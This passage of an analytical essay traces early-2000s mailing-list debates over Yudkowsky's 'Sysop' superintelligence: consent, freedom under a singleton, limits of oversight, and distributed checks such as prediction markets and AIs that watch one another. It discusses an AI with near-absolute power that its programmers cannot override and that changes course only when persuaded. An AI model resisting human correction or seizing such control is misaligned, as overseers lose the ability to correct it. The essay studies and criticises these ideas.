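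| What happens | A rule that checks signatures | A mind that judges consent |
|---|---|---|
| The friend lies about the effects, and she signs | Allows the erasure | Blocks it, if it detects the lie |
| She is unconscious and will die without an edit | Blocks the edit | Allows it, if it thinks she would have agreed |
| She understands and signs, but will probably regret it | Allows the erasure | May overrule her for her own good |
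| Halfway through, she no longer remembers why she wanted it | Continues unless she withdraws | Must choose between her earlier and present wishes |

The rule would probably make more mistakes than a well-meaning superintelligence, but people could predict them. Anyone who reads the rule knows that it won't stop a lie and can ask for a second opinion before signing. If a superintelligence refuses someone's request, that person may be unable to tell whether the refusal is a mistake or a good decision they don't understand.

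Human guardians could add judgement without giving the substrate a mind. The widow could name three people she trusts and let any two of them sign for her when she can't. The substrate would still check only signatures, and the guardians would interpret her situation. This would also help people like Egan's insane citizen, if they had chosen guardians while they were well. If each guardian has an independent 5% chance of betraying her, the chance that at least two do so is about 0.7%.

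Guardians can't protect someone who has never had a signature. If a torturer creates a new conscious being on their own property, a fixed rule protects the victim only if the rule's definition of a person already includes it. The torturer could get around a narrow definition by building something just outside it, but under a broad one nobody could write a game character without the character's permission. Fixed rules at the borders might be enough to stop one polis from conquering another, but stopping a hell polis, where the victims are created inside the borders, would take an enforcer that can recognize kinds of minds the enforcer's designers never imagined.

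## Would people under a Sysop be free, and could its mistakes be corrected?

An enforcer that recognized new kinds of minds would have to use its own judgement about what to forbid, and the people living under it could not overrule it. Several subscribers to the Extropians list thought that this alone would make those people unfree. Even Ames, who defended Friendliness against its critics in 2002, recalled that he had first reacted to the Sysop with a sense of extreme danger and had never entirely lost it.

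### The Standing Challenge

In March 2001 Robert Bradbury asked the list how anyone could know or control what other people did with their "computronium", matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible. Yudkowsky answered that people would own their computronium but control it through the Sysop API, the set of requests the Sysop accepts.

Gordon Worley, the advocate of Unix Reality, complained in *Sysop vs. Liberty* (2001) that his nanobots would make his computronium, and the Sysop would then tell him what he couldn't do with it. He thought most of the problems in history came from people trying to control resources that didn't belong to them. He would rather live free and risk destruction than live in a cage that protected him from everything short of the end of the universe. He thought either was better than the present, which he compared to a cage with spikes pointing inwards.

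A year earlier, Yudkowsky had estimated the odds in a similar choice. He told a subscriber called sayke that if a thousand people wanted to become superintelligences and fought each other, each would have a 0.1% chance of winning, compared with the 30% chance he gave the Sysop. But the 0.1% figure depends on the assumption that exactly one of them would survive, which Worley had no reason to accept.

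Yudkowsky then posted what he called his Standing Challenge. He asked people to name one concrete thing they should be able to do but that a Sysop wouldn't allow. Having nanobots fully under one's own control didn't count, because that was an intangible quality, so people had to say what they wanted to do with the nanobots. He maintained that "no decrement of freedom is involved".

Bradbury suggested making a conscious girlfriend who would take herself apart after 24 hours, with a built-in memory of having given informed consent. Yudkowsky called this "probably child abuse". He thought there might be a woman somewhere on Earth who had concluded, without coercion or false beliefs, that she wouldn't mind being copied, modified, used and erased to make another person a little happier. Bradbury could then borrow a copy of her. Her consent would be real because she had reached it herself, while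 the girlfriend would only have a built-in memory of consenting. But Yudkowsky would also let Bradbury modify the copy to suit himself, and after enough changes it is no longer clear that the copy is the person who agreed.

Four days later Bradbury asked whether someone who runs altered copies of themselves to see which changes work could take back the successful changes without the copies' permission. Yudkowsky said no. He said creators have some say over what they create, but the result is an independent citizen, however weak its mind. Bradbury concluded that he would only build things that behaved like conscious beings without meeting the legal definition, and Yudkowsky thought this was exactly as it should be. Bradbury also saw a parallel with animal rights, which he thought could seriously hamper science if people took them to their logical end.

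In Justin Corwin's scientific example, he wanted to simulate minds at or slightly below the human level to investigate a minor point in game theory. Most of them would get hurt, and he would kill them all at the end by reclaiming the matter. Yudkowsky asked how Corwin would like to find out that he was a model in someone's imagination and therefore had no rights. Corwin would have to run the simulation too coarsely to create any citizens. Yudkowsky didn't expect this to be a problem, but a coarse model may leave out the features of real minds that determine the answer to Corwin's question.

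Most people would probably agree with both refusals, since researchers today aren't allowed to injure unwilling subjects either. But the challenge was to name something that people *should* be able to do, so any example in which the Sysop has a good reason to refuse is disqualified, and Yudkowsky judged the reasons. Another subscriber, Emlyn, objected that nobody could answer without knowing what the Sysop would forbid. Yudkowsky replied that the issue was how far you expect the Sysop to decide correctly. His reply is about trust, but someone can trust a judge completely and still have lost the right to decide for themselves.

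Yudkowsky gave a harder case earlier the same day. He wrote that people could live in an immersive world based on the television series *Buffy the Vampire Slayer*, and even take on Buffy's personality and memories. But they would have to remember enough of the real world to keep consenting, because Buffy would never agree to stay in her world. Someone could forget everything only if the character they became would also consent, and Yudkowsky thought he was one of the few historical figures who might. This rule protects nobody else unless the person who wakes up as Buffy counts as a different person. Someone who believes they own their mind could reasonably call the rule a wrongful prohibition.

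When Corwin asked why he couldn't run away, Yudkowsky asked what he would build the starship from, since all the matter in the Solar System would be "SysopMatter". Anything Corwin's tools made when he reached Alpha Centauri would be SysopMatter too, and he would never notice unless he tried to hurt someone.

Jim Fehlinger offered "a reason to be nervous" about the Sysop. He said it would have to out-think any possible alliance of its clients, or they could conspire against it. As they grew, it would have to keep enhancing itself, perhaps forever, and it might change in some unforeseen way. He then asked whether a person could split off a private universe and leave the Sysop for good, whether two friends could go together, and whether all the clients could leave by unanimous decision.

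Yudkowsky allowed for a "lifeboat" free of the Sysop, but only in a catastrophe large enough to break the whole scheme, which he considered totally implausible. Torture might then return to the universe, but the alternative would have been extinction. He quoted Fehlinger's questions at the end of his message without answering them one by one. This limit on the lifeboat, together with his reply to Corwin, means that nobody could leave under normal conditions. Fehlinger's answer meets the terms of the challenge better than the others because leaving for good is something concrete that many people would say they should be able to do.

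### Physical law, prison and slavery

In June 2002 Eugen Leitl accused the Singularity Institute of planning to let a very small group write its idea of a consensus into a seed AI, which would enforce it as a "despot proxy". Yudkowsky replied that even a two-thirds majority of every sentient being on Earth could make moral errors, or lack the right to impose its view on the rest, so a Friendly AI had to be more than anyone's proxy. Leitl answered that when people enforce a consensus, at least none of them is omnipotent. Yudkowsky thought this made no difference, because a moral system is the same whether one mind or many carry it out.

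Leitl said that he had missed the point. Leitl mainly objected to the way the Sysop would enforce its rules, whatever they were. "Absolute control and absolute enforcement is intrinsically evil," he wrote, regardless of the nature of the deity in charge.

Yudkowsky asked whether the laws of physics were intrinsically evil too. He saw no moral difference between giving someone an error message when they point a gun at him and threatening them with life in prison, except that the error message works better and involves no retribution. Modern societies outlaw slavery by threatening slaveholders, which works imperfectly and causes fear and pain as side effects. He couldn't see why making slavery physically impossible would be worse.

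The comparison with physics is the weaker of his two replies, because a Sysop decides which acts to block, and a person it wrongs therefore has a complaint against someone. Gravity restricts people more tightly than any government does, but nobody could have arranged it differently or granted an exception.

His comparison with prison is harder to answer, because a murder that never happens is better than one that somebody goes to prison for. But people would lose the ability to disobey a bad law. In the United States, the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required people in free states to help return those who had escaped from slavery. Many people broke it, and some of those they hid stayed free. If the physical world had enforced the act, nobody could have hidden anyone. Yudkowsky's Sysop would enforce a much better rule, but absolute enforcement makes it more important to get the rule right. If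 ordinary police stop nine violations out of ten, perfect enforcement would save the remaining tenth of the victims when the rule is good, but it would also trap the tenth who would have got away when the rule is bad.

Leitl also thought that a consensus that people work out as they go can adapt, while an iron fist would cause stagnation. Yudkowsky replied that a Friendly AI would work out how people form and improve their opinions and carry that process further, rather than memorize its programmers' opinions. The rules could therefore change, but only when the AI was persuaded. Human reforms, by contrast, have often begun with a few people acting on a view that the authorities rejected.

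The two men also disagreed about mind control. Leitl said it made no difference to his argument whether the Sysop used a hard block, which stops an act, or a soft one, which adjusts the person's thinking so that they never try it. Yudkowsky called the soft kind "entirely evil" and asked why anyone would confuse the two. He was right to insist on the difference, because people can still object to a rule that stops their guns from firing, unless the Sysop has adjusted their minds.

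Leitl called a singleton "an infinitely narrow bottleneck" that takes a lot of choice out of the world. Yudkowsky disagreed, saying that society and physics already left him with far fewer choices than he would have inside a Friendly singleton. He added that if several entities had full control of the hardware, the social rules that kept them from killing one another might be much harsher than a Sysop's. He had argued in May that people are far freer when nobody can threaten their lives than when they must constantly defend themselves.

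### The kind master

Whether more choices and fewer threats make people free depends on what freedom is. In a 1958 lecture, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin described a common view that people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with them. Yudkowsky assumes this view in his challenge, since he asks for a list of blocked acts.

In *Republicanism* (1997), the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit defined freedom as the absence of domination, an idea he traced back to ancient Rome. For Pettit, one agent dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, meaning that nothing forces it to take the other's interests into account. A slave whose master is so kind that he never gives an order is still unfree, because he does as he likes only with the master's permission. Power can therefore make people unfree even if it is never used. Laws need not make people unfree, provided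 that the people living under them control them.

A Sysop would hardly ever interfere, so its citizens would be very free by Berlin's standard, but by Pettit's they would look much like the slave. A subscriber who called himself Reason came close to this objection in August 2001, when he argued that no society can be truly libertarian, since it would have to use force against anyone who tried to replace it with another system. He asked what would stop a group from using its freedom to dismantle the Sysop. Brian Atkins answered that the Sysop would. He said everyone would be "ABSOLUTELY FREE" except to mess with people who didn't want it, and that they could still get rid of the Sysop, but would only have to convince it that this was the most Friendly thing to do. Pettit's slave is in the same position, since he can ask his master for freedom.

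One way to defend the Sysop is to say that it is a tool, like a lock on a house, and so can't be anyone's master. In March 2000 Yudkowsky told sayke that people don't control their own quarks or neurons either, and that keeping control just means using the tool most likely to work. He called the choice between seeing the Sysop as a tool and as a competing agent "essentially subjective". Yet when sayke proposed to be the peace treaty in person, Yudkowsky refused, partly because sayke was "an agent, not a tool". By 2002 he wanted to build an independent moral philosopher that reached its own conclusions, which is plainly an agent. The change protected people from mistakes in the programmers' instructions, but it meant Yudkowsky could no longer defend the Sysop as just a tool.

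A better defence is that a Friendly AI would consider people's interests because it wanted to, and would keep wanting to. Pettit could reply that the slave's master may be just as reliably kind, and that freedom requires a check outside the master's own character. There are practical reasons to want such a check on human masters, since their moods change and their slaves pass to someone else when they die. A machine with permanently stable goals might have neither problem, but its citizens would have to trust that its goals were stable.

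By Pettit's standard, domination depends on what an agent is able to do, so a superintelligence that declined to become a Sysop and left everyone alone would still dominate them. *Creating Friendly AI* warned that the first transhuman AI able to modify itself would have, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world", and that the only open question was how much of that power it would choose to use. People who accept Pettit's view have to object to building any superintelligence that others can't restrain, as Leitl did.

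Pettit would also object to a world without a Sysop if its strongest inhabitants could do as they liked with the rest. Republicans usually want a state strong enough to protect people from one another and citizens strong enough to control the state. Citizens might control a Sysop through a switch that turns it off. If a simple majority could use the switch, it could turn the Sysop off in order to enslave everyone else. If the switch required a unanimous vote, as in Fehlinger's last question, it would be nearly useless. Among six billion people who each had only a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, the probability that nobody refused would be e⁻⁶, or about 0.25%. No voting threshold would protect victims whom a torturer had yet to create, because they would have no vote.

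How much the Sysop would have to decide for other people depends on its task. In December 2001 Atkins told the SL4 list that a Sysop was about creating "the most perfect universe possible" within the laws of physics, not about perfect safety. Jeff Bone, who otherwise supported the institute, replied that no definition of a perfect universe would satisfy everyone. He considered even "safe" a subjective value judgement, and thought it might be dangerous to ask a Power to provide safety. Writing three months after the 11 September attacks, he feared that concern for security would prevail over both liberty and progress. A Sysop that set out to perfect the universe would have to make most such judgements itself, while one that only blocked assaults would leave most of them to its citizens.

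### What an enlightened despot has to know

Even if people accepted a Sysop as their master, it might not know enough to rule them well. Anders Sandberg called the Sysop an enlightened despot in a new science-fiction setting. He argued in August 2001 that enlightened despots make bad rulers "because they cannot exist", since they would need accurate information about everybody's preferences, which no human ruler can have.

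Sandberg had been wary of such rulers for years. In March 1999 he joked that the computer game *Civilization II* had taught him how frightening they can be. A player who judges a city's happiness by a single measure can improve it by sending the city's musketeers to certain death, because the citizens will then no longer have any boys in the field to be unhappy about.

The objection resembles the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that no central planner can gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people. Reason called the Sysop "wishful socialist central-planning type thinking", though he admitted planning might work with enough processing power. Atkins said the Sysop had nothing to do with planning. He compared it to the American Constitution, which prevents certain things without limiting what develops on top of it.

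He was right about preferences. A planner has to know what millions of people want in order to decide what to produce, while a Sysop that only blocks unwanted acts has to know whether the person affected objects, and it can usually ask. But asking doesn't help with crimes whose victims can't speak up, and it doesn't reveal what a clever citizen is secretly preparing.

Sandberg also expected oversight to take more and more resources, because the ruler would have to become more complex whenever any part of society did. Atkins thought the Sysop needed to be only as intelligent as the most complex single entity under it. It would have to evaluate each new thing only once, and would then keep the "recipe". It could also send copies of itself wherever society spread. He expected the resources it needed to stay fairly stable, like those used for electricity or government today.

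Atkins's estimate leaves out Fehlinger's conspirators. In a civilization of a million citizens with equal computing power, a Sysop that matched one of them would use about a millionth of the total, while one that matched all of them together would use half. Yudkowsky pictured the Sysop as the largest mind in its civilization by several orders of magnitude. If it had a thousand times as much computing power as each citizen, it would use only about 0.1% of the total, but an alliance of 1,001 citizens would have more. The alliance might still lose, because the Sysop would also control the matter through which the conspirators had to act. But Atkins's recipes would be of limited use against them, because their minds would keep changing as they learned.

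In May 2002, Leitl wrote that he could not see how a Sysop would use much less than 90% of a civilization's available resources. He assumed that a mature civilization would already be using every atom and joule, so the Sysop would have to take its resources from its citizens. Each citizen would probably need a separate warden, and each warden would have to be smarter than the smartest citizen. Since an act may have consequences years later, every warden would also have to model the whole world to predict them.

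Yudkowsky answered that the Sysop didn't need perfect prediction, because anyone who violates another person's wishes has to manipulate something that belongs to that person, and the Sysop could readily detect this. If you took an action so subtle that even the Sysop couldn't tell whether it was good or bad for you, that was "your own lookout". This answer removes the need for most of Leitl's wardens, at least for crimes against a neighbour, but it offers much less protection to victims whom somebody creates on their own property.

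He added that even a 90% loss would be bearable. Citizens would have 10⁵¹ bytes of memory in the Solar System instead of 10⁵², which he thought would feel more like a loss of 2%. The 2% seems to come from comparing the exponents, since 51 is about 2% less than 52. This makes sense if each tenfold increase in memory improves a life by the same amount. But it doesn't work for the number of lives, because if every citizen needs a fixed minimum of memory, a tenth of the memory supports only a tenth as many citizens.

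### What undecidability rules out

Sandberg also worried that some threats are undecidable, a problem that more computing power would not remove. In September 2002 he stated the idea more precisely. Any security system is in effect a program that reads an input, such as a design for a nanomachine, and answers "allowed" or "disallowed". For its answers to always be correct, the set of things it allows must be finite. If it accepts designs of any complexity, it will sometimes let through something dangerous or freeze.

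A version of Turing's argument shows why. Suppose an overseer examines every program before it runs, and somebody submits a program called Contrary, which contains a copy of the overseer and uses it to examine Contrary itself. If the copy answers "allowed", Contrary does something terrible, and otherwise it does nothing. So the overseer lets a disaster through if it allows Contrary, and blocks a program that would have done nothing if it refuses or never answers.

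The overseer can therefore avoid every disaster by refusing whatever it can't verify, but it will then also refuse some harmless things. Programmers routinely accept this trade-off, since many compilers reject any program whose data types don't provably match, including some that would have run without error. For a Sysop, Contrary also strictly answers the Standing Challenge, though few people would mind losing it.

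The argument leaves open how much else the overseer would have to forbid. That depends on how many harmless things are hard to verify, and when real threats are rare, the overseer could forbid far more harmless things than dangerous ones. Suppose one new design in a million is dangerous, and the overseer can prove 90% of the harmless ones safe. It then refuses about 100,000 harmless designs for every dangerous one it stops. If the designs are for new kinds of minds, the harmless ones it refuses may include much of what transhumanists hoped to become, as Sandberg feared.

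Atkins was unimpressed by the mathematics. He replied that the Sysop could simulate anything it encountered to see what it did, unless the thing was bigger than the Sysop itself. This is partly true, because a program can't play Contrary's trick if it has too little memory to run the overseer. Turing's theorem also assumes a computer with unlimited memory. Powell (2009) explained the finite case on SL4 in *Alan Turing's results are profound, but not relevant here*. A computer with *N* possible states must either stop or repeat an earlier state within *N* + 1 steps, and once it repeats a state it will loop forever. An observer who records the states can always find out which happens.

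But *N* is enormous. A memory of *b* bits has 2^*b* possible states, so 300 bits already have about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Powell thought the check could be practical if programmers broke software into small parts, but he had squared the number of bits instead of raising 2 to that power. With the right formula, a part that uses a few megabytes has far too many states to check exhaustively. Mathematical proofs about a program's structure can often do better, though only for programs written with proof in mind.

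Simulation has other limits. If a machine will wait a thousand years before it attacks, a simulation must cover those thousand years to reveal the danger. And if the suspicious thing is a mind, an accurate simulation of it is another mind. Yudkowsky had told Corwin that nobody may run a simulation detailed enough to create citizens who get hurt. A Sysop that tested a suspected torturer by simulating the torture in that much detail would itself be torturing the simulated victims.

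Sandberg had also pointed out that the Sysop might meet a threat it couldn't handle. Atkins said it would warn everyone it could, and in December he added that people could then decide for themselves what to do. Bone replied that a warning is useful only if it comes early. For some disasters, he said, that would require a very detailed simulation well in advance, and physics limits how accurate such a simulation can be. He also thought a distributed swarm of computers would survive many disasters that could destroy a single world-sized machine. A Sysop could use such a swarm, but this would protect it only from accidents that strike one place at a time, not from a mistake that every part shared.

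### When the only power is wrong

Bostrom considered this kind of shared mistake a major risk of any singleton. If a state goes bad, some people suffer, but "if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad". He also listed several things that limit the damage in a divided world but would be absent in a bad singleton. Competitors may overtake a state that stagnates, and other states may invade it or intervene. Its people may emigrate, foreign inventions may filter in, and the example of a more successful society may inspire reform or revolution.

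Several of these forces helped bring down East Germany. About three million people left for the West before the government built the Berlin Wall in 1961. Those who stayed could see on West German television how their neighbours lived. When Hungary opened its border in 1989, people started leaving again, and the government fell within months. People under a bad Sysop would have no outside society to flee to or compare with their own. In his reply to Corwin, Yudkowsky rules out emigration even to another star.

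These protections may also fail in a world of many powers, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to the Sysop. A hell polis with perfect defences would be as permanent as a bad singleton, but it would contain only a fraction of the population.

The possibility of recovery matters a great deal. Suppose that in each century a good independent state has a 10% chance of going bad, and a bad one has a 50% chance of recovering. In the long run, one state in six is bad at any given time. Suppose also that a singleton is ten times as reliable, with only a 1% chance of going bad in a century, but can never recover. The probability that it has gone bad reaches one in six after about 18 centuries and approaches certainty the longer it lasts. Fehlinger had made the same point when he wrote that "forever is such a long time".

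A singleton can avoid this only if its risk keeps falling. If the 1% risk halved every century, the total risk over all time would stay below 2%. A supporter of the Sysop could hope for such a decline, since a mind that grows more intelligent might also get better at preserving its goals. Fehlinger feared the reverse, because every enhancement is another chance for something to change.

Yudkowsky replied to Fehlinger that the Sysop would correct itself. He argued that the scheme was only a means to good results, so a Friendly AI would drop the scheme if it failed. Atkins likewise told Sandberg that the AI could change its approach if a better one turned up.

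This is a good answer to a mistake about facts. Suppose the Sysop exists because the AI expected polises to attack one another, and it later discovers a defence that takes few resources and makes attack impossible. An AI that wants to benefit people would have good reason to give up powers it no longer needs. But the AI might instead have a slightly wrong idea of what benefits people. For example, it might count anyone who doesn't object as consenting, including people who are unhappy but silent. It would then judge the scheme a success and have no reason to abandon it, even though the scheme was failing by our standards.

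Yudkowsky acknowledged this condition when he told Leitl that a mind can catch its programmers' mistakes "if the mind can see the mistake as a mistake". He also thought the programmers didn't need to specify Friendliness completely, as long as they referred to it unambiguously. In the same way, before Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem, someone who didn't know whether it was true could have told an AI to find out, and the AI would have filled in the answer once it was clever enough.

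The comparison shows how an AI could come to know more about morality than its makers. But Fermat's Last Theorem is easy to refer to because mathematicians agreed on exactly what it stated before they knew whether it was true. Nobody has an equally exact statement of what it means to benefit people. If the programmers referred to something slightly different, greater intelligence would only help the AI to work out that other thing correctly.

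Someone else would then have to notice the mistake. Yudkowsky had decided against giving the programmers an override and wanted them to have no privileged position once the AI was running. Citizens could argue with the Sysop, and Yudkowsky expected a Friendly AI to read Leitl's objections one day and judge which of the two men had been thinking clearly. Such appeals would work well if the AI's judgement were sound, but it would then make few mistakes that needed correcting. Citizens might also not know what to complain about, because they would have few chances to learn what the Sysop forbade if it stayed invisible until someone tried a forbidden act.

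Bostrom suggested that a good singleton might reduce the danger by deliberately maintaining different societies inside itself. They could learn from one another's failures, and people could move between them. But they would all live under the same enforcer, so none of them could show what life would be like without it unless some matter remained outside its control. Dissidents could use that matter as a refuge from a bad Sysop, but torturers could use it just as easily to escape a good one.

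## Could many powers keep one another in check?

A world without a Sysop would have plenty of refuges, but the people in them would have to deal with aggressors themselves. Anyone who prefers such a world has to explain who would notice an aggressor, who would respond and how fast, and whether the plan still works if attack is easier than defence.

### A society that recovers from its disasters

In August 2001, Brian Atkins asked what stable state there could be besides a Sysop or total death. Sandberg replied that "stable states are dead states" and suggested instead an "eternally growing selforganised critical state", in which disasters happen but countermeasures also emerge.

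The term comes from physics, where Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld introduced self-organised criticality in 1987 with a model of a sandpile. Grains fall one at a time onto a grid. When a square holds four grains, it topples and passes one to each neighbour, which may then topple too. Without outside adjustment, the pile settles into a state where the next grain may move nothing or set off an avalanche across the whole grid. A system is self-organised critical if it reaches such a state on its own, where a small disturbance can have effects of any size.

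These avalanches have no typical size, unlike adult heights, which cluster around an average and never differ by a factor of ten. Avalanche sizes roughly follow a power law, in which the probability of an event of at least size *x* is proportional to *x*^−*α*. If *α* is 1, events at least ten times any given size are a tenth as common as events of at least that size.

This is a problem for Sandberg, because the law doesn't rule out extinction. Suppose that six billion people suffer one disaster a year that kills at least 1,000 of them. A disaster large enough to kill everyone would then happen roughly once every six million years if *α* is 1, but once every 2,400 years if *α* is 0.5. In 2018 the computer scientist Aaron Clauset found an exponent of roughly 0.5 for battle deaths in wars between states since 1823. But even the worst of those wars killed only a small part of humanity, and nobody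 knows whether the pattern would hold for much larger ones.

Growth helps only if large disasters are rare enough. If the number of disasters rises in proportion to the population *N*, the rate of disasters that kill everyone is proportional to *N* × *N*^−*α*, or *N*^(1−*α*). Growth therefore makes a society safer if *α* is greater than 1 and more dangerous if *α* is less than 1. If *α* is 1, growth makes no difference.

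Dispersal is more promising because it puts gaps in the sandpile that an avalanche may not be able to cross. Distance also gives people time to prepare. If attackers travel at half the speed of light towards a colony ten light-years away, news of them arrives ten years before they do. At 99% of the speed of light, the colony gets about five weeks' warning. A dispersed society could survive an attacker who wins every local battle if news from the first places attacked travels faster than the attack and the other colonists can use the time to escape or build a defence. But humanity in 2001 lived on one planet, and Sandberg admitted a month later that "we can't scatter into space yet".

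Unlike grains of sand, people can also learn from disasters. Foresters have found that putting out every small fire lets dead wood build up and feed a larger one. A society that never had to handle a small catastrophe might likewise be unprepared for a big one. Samantha Atkins made a related point in September 2000, arguing that a protector might take away much of people's reason to improve themselves. But learning requires survivors, so it gives no protection against a disaster that kills everyone.

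Brian Atkins dismissed this as gambling. Sandberg's society would have to expect a "relatively small" catastrophe that killed 100,000 people from time to time, and Atkins disliked even that. Sandberg had conceded that his sketch was "complex, messy and hard to analyse in detail", and thought this put it at an unfair disadvantage against simpler ideas such as a Sysop or a ban on dangerous technology. Atkins answered that the burden of proof was as much on Sandberg as on him.

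He was right about that, since Sandberg gave no reason to think people would survive the worst disasters. But building a Sysop would also mean taking one large risk at the start, instead of the smaller one that Sandberg's society would take every year.

### EarthWeb

Sandberg didn't explain where the countermeasures would come from. Alex Future Bokov had proposed one answer the year before, an "EarthWeb" that would serve as the world's guardian. In *Earthweb*, Stiegler (1999) imagined a series of alien warships called Shivas that no fleet can destroy and that can only be stopped from inside. Five soldiers, the Angels, board the fifth Shiva while about four billion people follow them online and try to help.

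The public helps mainly through a prediction market. Hanson had proposed such markets, which he called "idea futures". He wanted people to bet on most controversial questions and to treat the current odds as the best available expert consensus. A contract might pay one dollar if a statement turns out to be true. If the contract sells for 35 cents, the traders together give the statement about a 35% chance, and anyone with better information can make money by correcting the price.

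Baen's *A Crack in the Wall*, a chapter from the novel, follows one forecast during a battle. Peter, a listener, hears something odd in a recording from the ship and concludes that a wall has cracked. His mother sells this as a forecast. Paolo, an analyst, knows that the aliens build without flaws, so he infers that repair robots have sealed off a corridor. Jessica, who works with Earth's defence forces, then wonders whether the robots have also sealed the entrance to the control room. The man directing the Angels has missed this possibility, perhaps because he is in love with their leader. Jessica pays Peter's mother to check older recordings and puts the question on the market. The odds swing wildly, then settle at around 35%.

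Hibbert (1999), in a review also called *Earthweb*, admired how people with very different expertise solve problems together, and called the book "pure libertarian". The book suited the Extropians because nobody has to be in charge of the thinking. Vinge and More both praised it on the cover.

Bokov argued that an EarthWeb would be easier to build than a superintelligence, friendly to human goals by definition, and possibly good enough to prevent a runaway disaster. Yudkowsky doubted all of this. He wrote that the network could combine thousands of flashes of genius, but each would still have to fit inside one human mind. The network would also depend on other humans to tell genius from stupidity. If people with a blind prejudice against AI held most of the betting money, the odds would reflect their prejudice.

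Markets correct such errors because people who bet badly run out of money. But this takes several rounds of similar questions with clear answers, and Yudkowsky pointed out that Friendly AI doesn't offer them. The same problem arises in the novel, where one character expects the market to drop the forecast about the crack without paying anyone, because nobody will go back with a sledgehammer to check. Bets on extinction are worse still, because a trader who correctly predicts that an AI will kill everyone can't collect the winnings. The market price will therefore tend to understate the danger.

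An EarthWeb can detect a threat and suggest a plan, but somebody else has to act on it, as the Angels do. Bokov's solution was the "MatterOS", a layer of software that would control all matter and could enforce the consensus of a market as easily as the will of an AI. Yudkowsky replied that humans couldn't write a secure one. Programmers had not even managed to build a reliable barrier around Java programs, and he expected "the first woodpecker that came along" to end up controlling the Solar System. The MatterOS would also have ended the balance of powers, because a market that controlled all matter and couldn't be overthrown would be a singleton in which the richest traders had the most influence.

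Samantha Atkins suggested that machine agents could join the network and make the fastest decisions. Yudkowsky answered that a thought needs a single brain with fast internal connections, so either one of the machines would be superintelligent or the network would still think at a human level. He didn't consider a network of several superintelligences, the arrangement in most later proposals. He also asked whether an EarthWeb could remain stable for a million years, as he thought a superintelligence could. Bokov didn't need it to last that long, since even a few decades of protection would have been useful.

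Speed is a more immediate problem. If a market took half an hour to identify Drexler's replicator, which copies itself every 1,000 seconds, and governments took another day to act, the replicators would double 88 times before anyone responded. An EarthWeb therefore works best against slow threats, or against enemies that forces already in place can fight.

### Watching the watchers

David Brin, a physicist and science-fiction writer, wanted everyone to take part in detection. In *The Transparent Society*, Brin (1998) argued that gnat-sized cameras would make it more important than ever to "watch the watchers". He called for "reciprocal transparency", in which citizens can observe the authorities as closely as the authorities observe them.

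Sandberg (2001), in *Problem of destruction*, written on 11 September, wrote that technology kept increasing the damage one person could do and that countermeasures seldom worked against irrational people. He thought that suggesting a Sysop amounted to asking for Big Brother and assuming that this one would work and never become corrupt. He considered transparency one of the more promising partial solutions, since it might discourage some attackers and expose others before they acted. He wanted to combine it with safeguards that a new regime couldn't easily remove, perhaps "distributed encrypted legal smart contracts", meaning agreements that software enforces automatically.

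Samantha Atkins proposed protecting likely targets as well, for example by shooting down aircraft that strayed off course. Sandberg replied that hardening many targets was expensive and that shooting down stray aircraft would sometimes kill innocent people. Atkins also insisted that transparency must not become a "1-way mirror". American officials claimed the right to record citizens, she wrote, while some courts and laws forbade citizens to record officials. Charles Hixson, another subscriber, added that where power is unequal, people should expect the laws to strengthen the imbalance. Transparency can therefore help to preserve a balance of power but may not be able to create one.

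In Brin's society, ordinary people notice the aggressor, and the police, courts or neighbours respond. This can take days or longer, so it works only if an attack takes time to prepare and the preparations look suspicious. It would do little against someone who could turn an ordinary household machine into a weapon in a minute.

Brin later extended the idea to AI in WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*. He argued that people will soon be too slow to catch an AI that cheats, but that other AIs will be fast enough. He therefore wanted AIs to be separate individuals "of relatively equal competitive strength", each with a registered identity tied to specific hardware. They would earn extra memory or processing power by reporting one another's misdeeds. People and other AIs would refuse to do business with any AI that failed an identity check. In Techstrong TV's *The 50-Year Mistake* (2026),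 an interview about his book on AI, Brin also called for "white hat" AIs to fight the bad ones.

Suppose that an aggressor must recruit a majority of equally strong AIs to win, and that each one it approaches has an independent 20% chance of reporting it. Among 11 AIs, it needs five allies and has about a one-in-three chance of recruiting them without being reported. Among 101, it needs 50, and the chance falls to about 1 in 70,000. In this simple model, adding AIs makes a successful conspiracy much harder, even if it also adds aggressors, as the deck-of-cards argument holds.

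The advantage disappears if the AIs are all copies of one model, because they may all give the aggressor the same answer. It also disappears if the aggressor doesn't need allies. Refusing to trade with an AI works only while that AI depends on other people's electricity, chips or money. Nothing in the scheme keeps the AIs equally strong if one finds a way to improve itself much faster than the rest.

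Brin (2026), in *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence*, concedes that a society with widely spread power may be less stable than a pyramid with a few rulers. He also accepts that "some entity has to create the regulations", because competition breaks down without them. He hopes that AIs will create "just barely enough overmind" to regulate their rivalry. If nobody could overthrow this overmind, it would be much like Bostrom's nearly invisible singleton.

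Brin gives AIs two reasons to choose this arrangement. The first is that open competition has produced far more wealth and caught far more errors than rule from above. The second is that he takes the absence of visible aliens as a sign that most civilizations became top-down hierarchies and stagnated. But the productivity of open competition doesn't prevent one power from conquering the others, and there are many other possible explanations for why we see no aliens.

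### Shields without a centre

*Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, a paper by Peterson, Miller and Duettmann from around 2017, contains a more detailed plan. Christine Peterson was from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group, and Mark S. Miller was the computer scientist behind the idea of nanarchy. The paper distinguishes three ways of monitoring dangerous technology. A government can watch everyone, which tends to lead to abuse. Everyone can watch everyone, as Brin proposed, which limits abuse but destroys privacy. Or an automatic network can watch and reveal information to humans only when someone exceeds a limit that people agreed on beforehand.

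Peterson and colleagues preferred the automatic network, though they admitted it would be hard to build. A small laboratory is much harder to find than a nuclear plant, and the survival of the illegal drug trade shows that governments can't suppress even a large secret industry. They cite ThinThread, which William Binney developed at the US National Security Agency, as an early attempt. It kept data about individuals encrypted unless a judge found probable cause. The agency cancelled it just before 11 September 2001 and eventually used a similar system without the protections. Because one organisation controlled ThinThread and could replace it, Peterson and colleagues wanted an open design that no single group could change.

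Their proposed defence was a version of Drexler's active shield in which many watchers also watch one another. Like Drexler's, it would act without waiting for orders. If a watcher malfunctioned, the others would act against it. Such a shield can tolerate some bad watchers, but only if defence is strong enough for the working ones to beat both them and the attackers.

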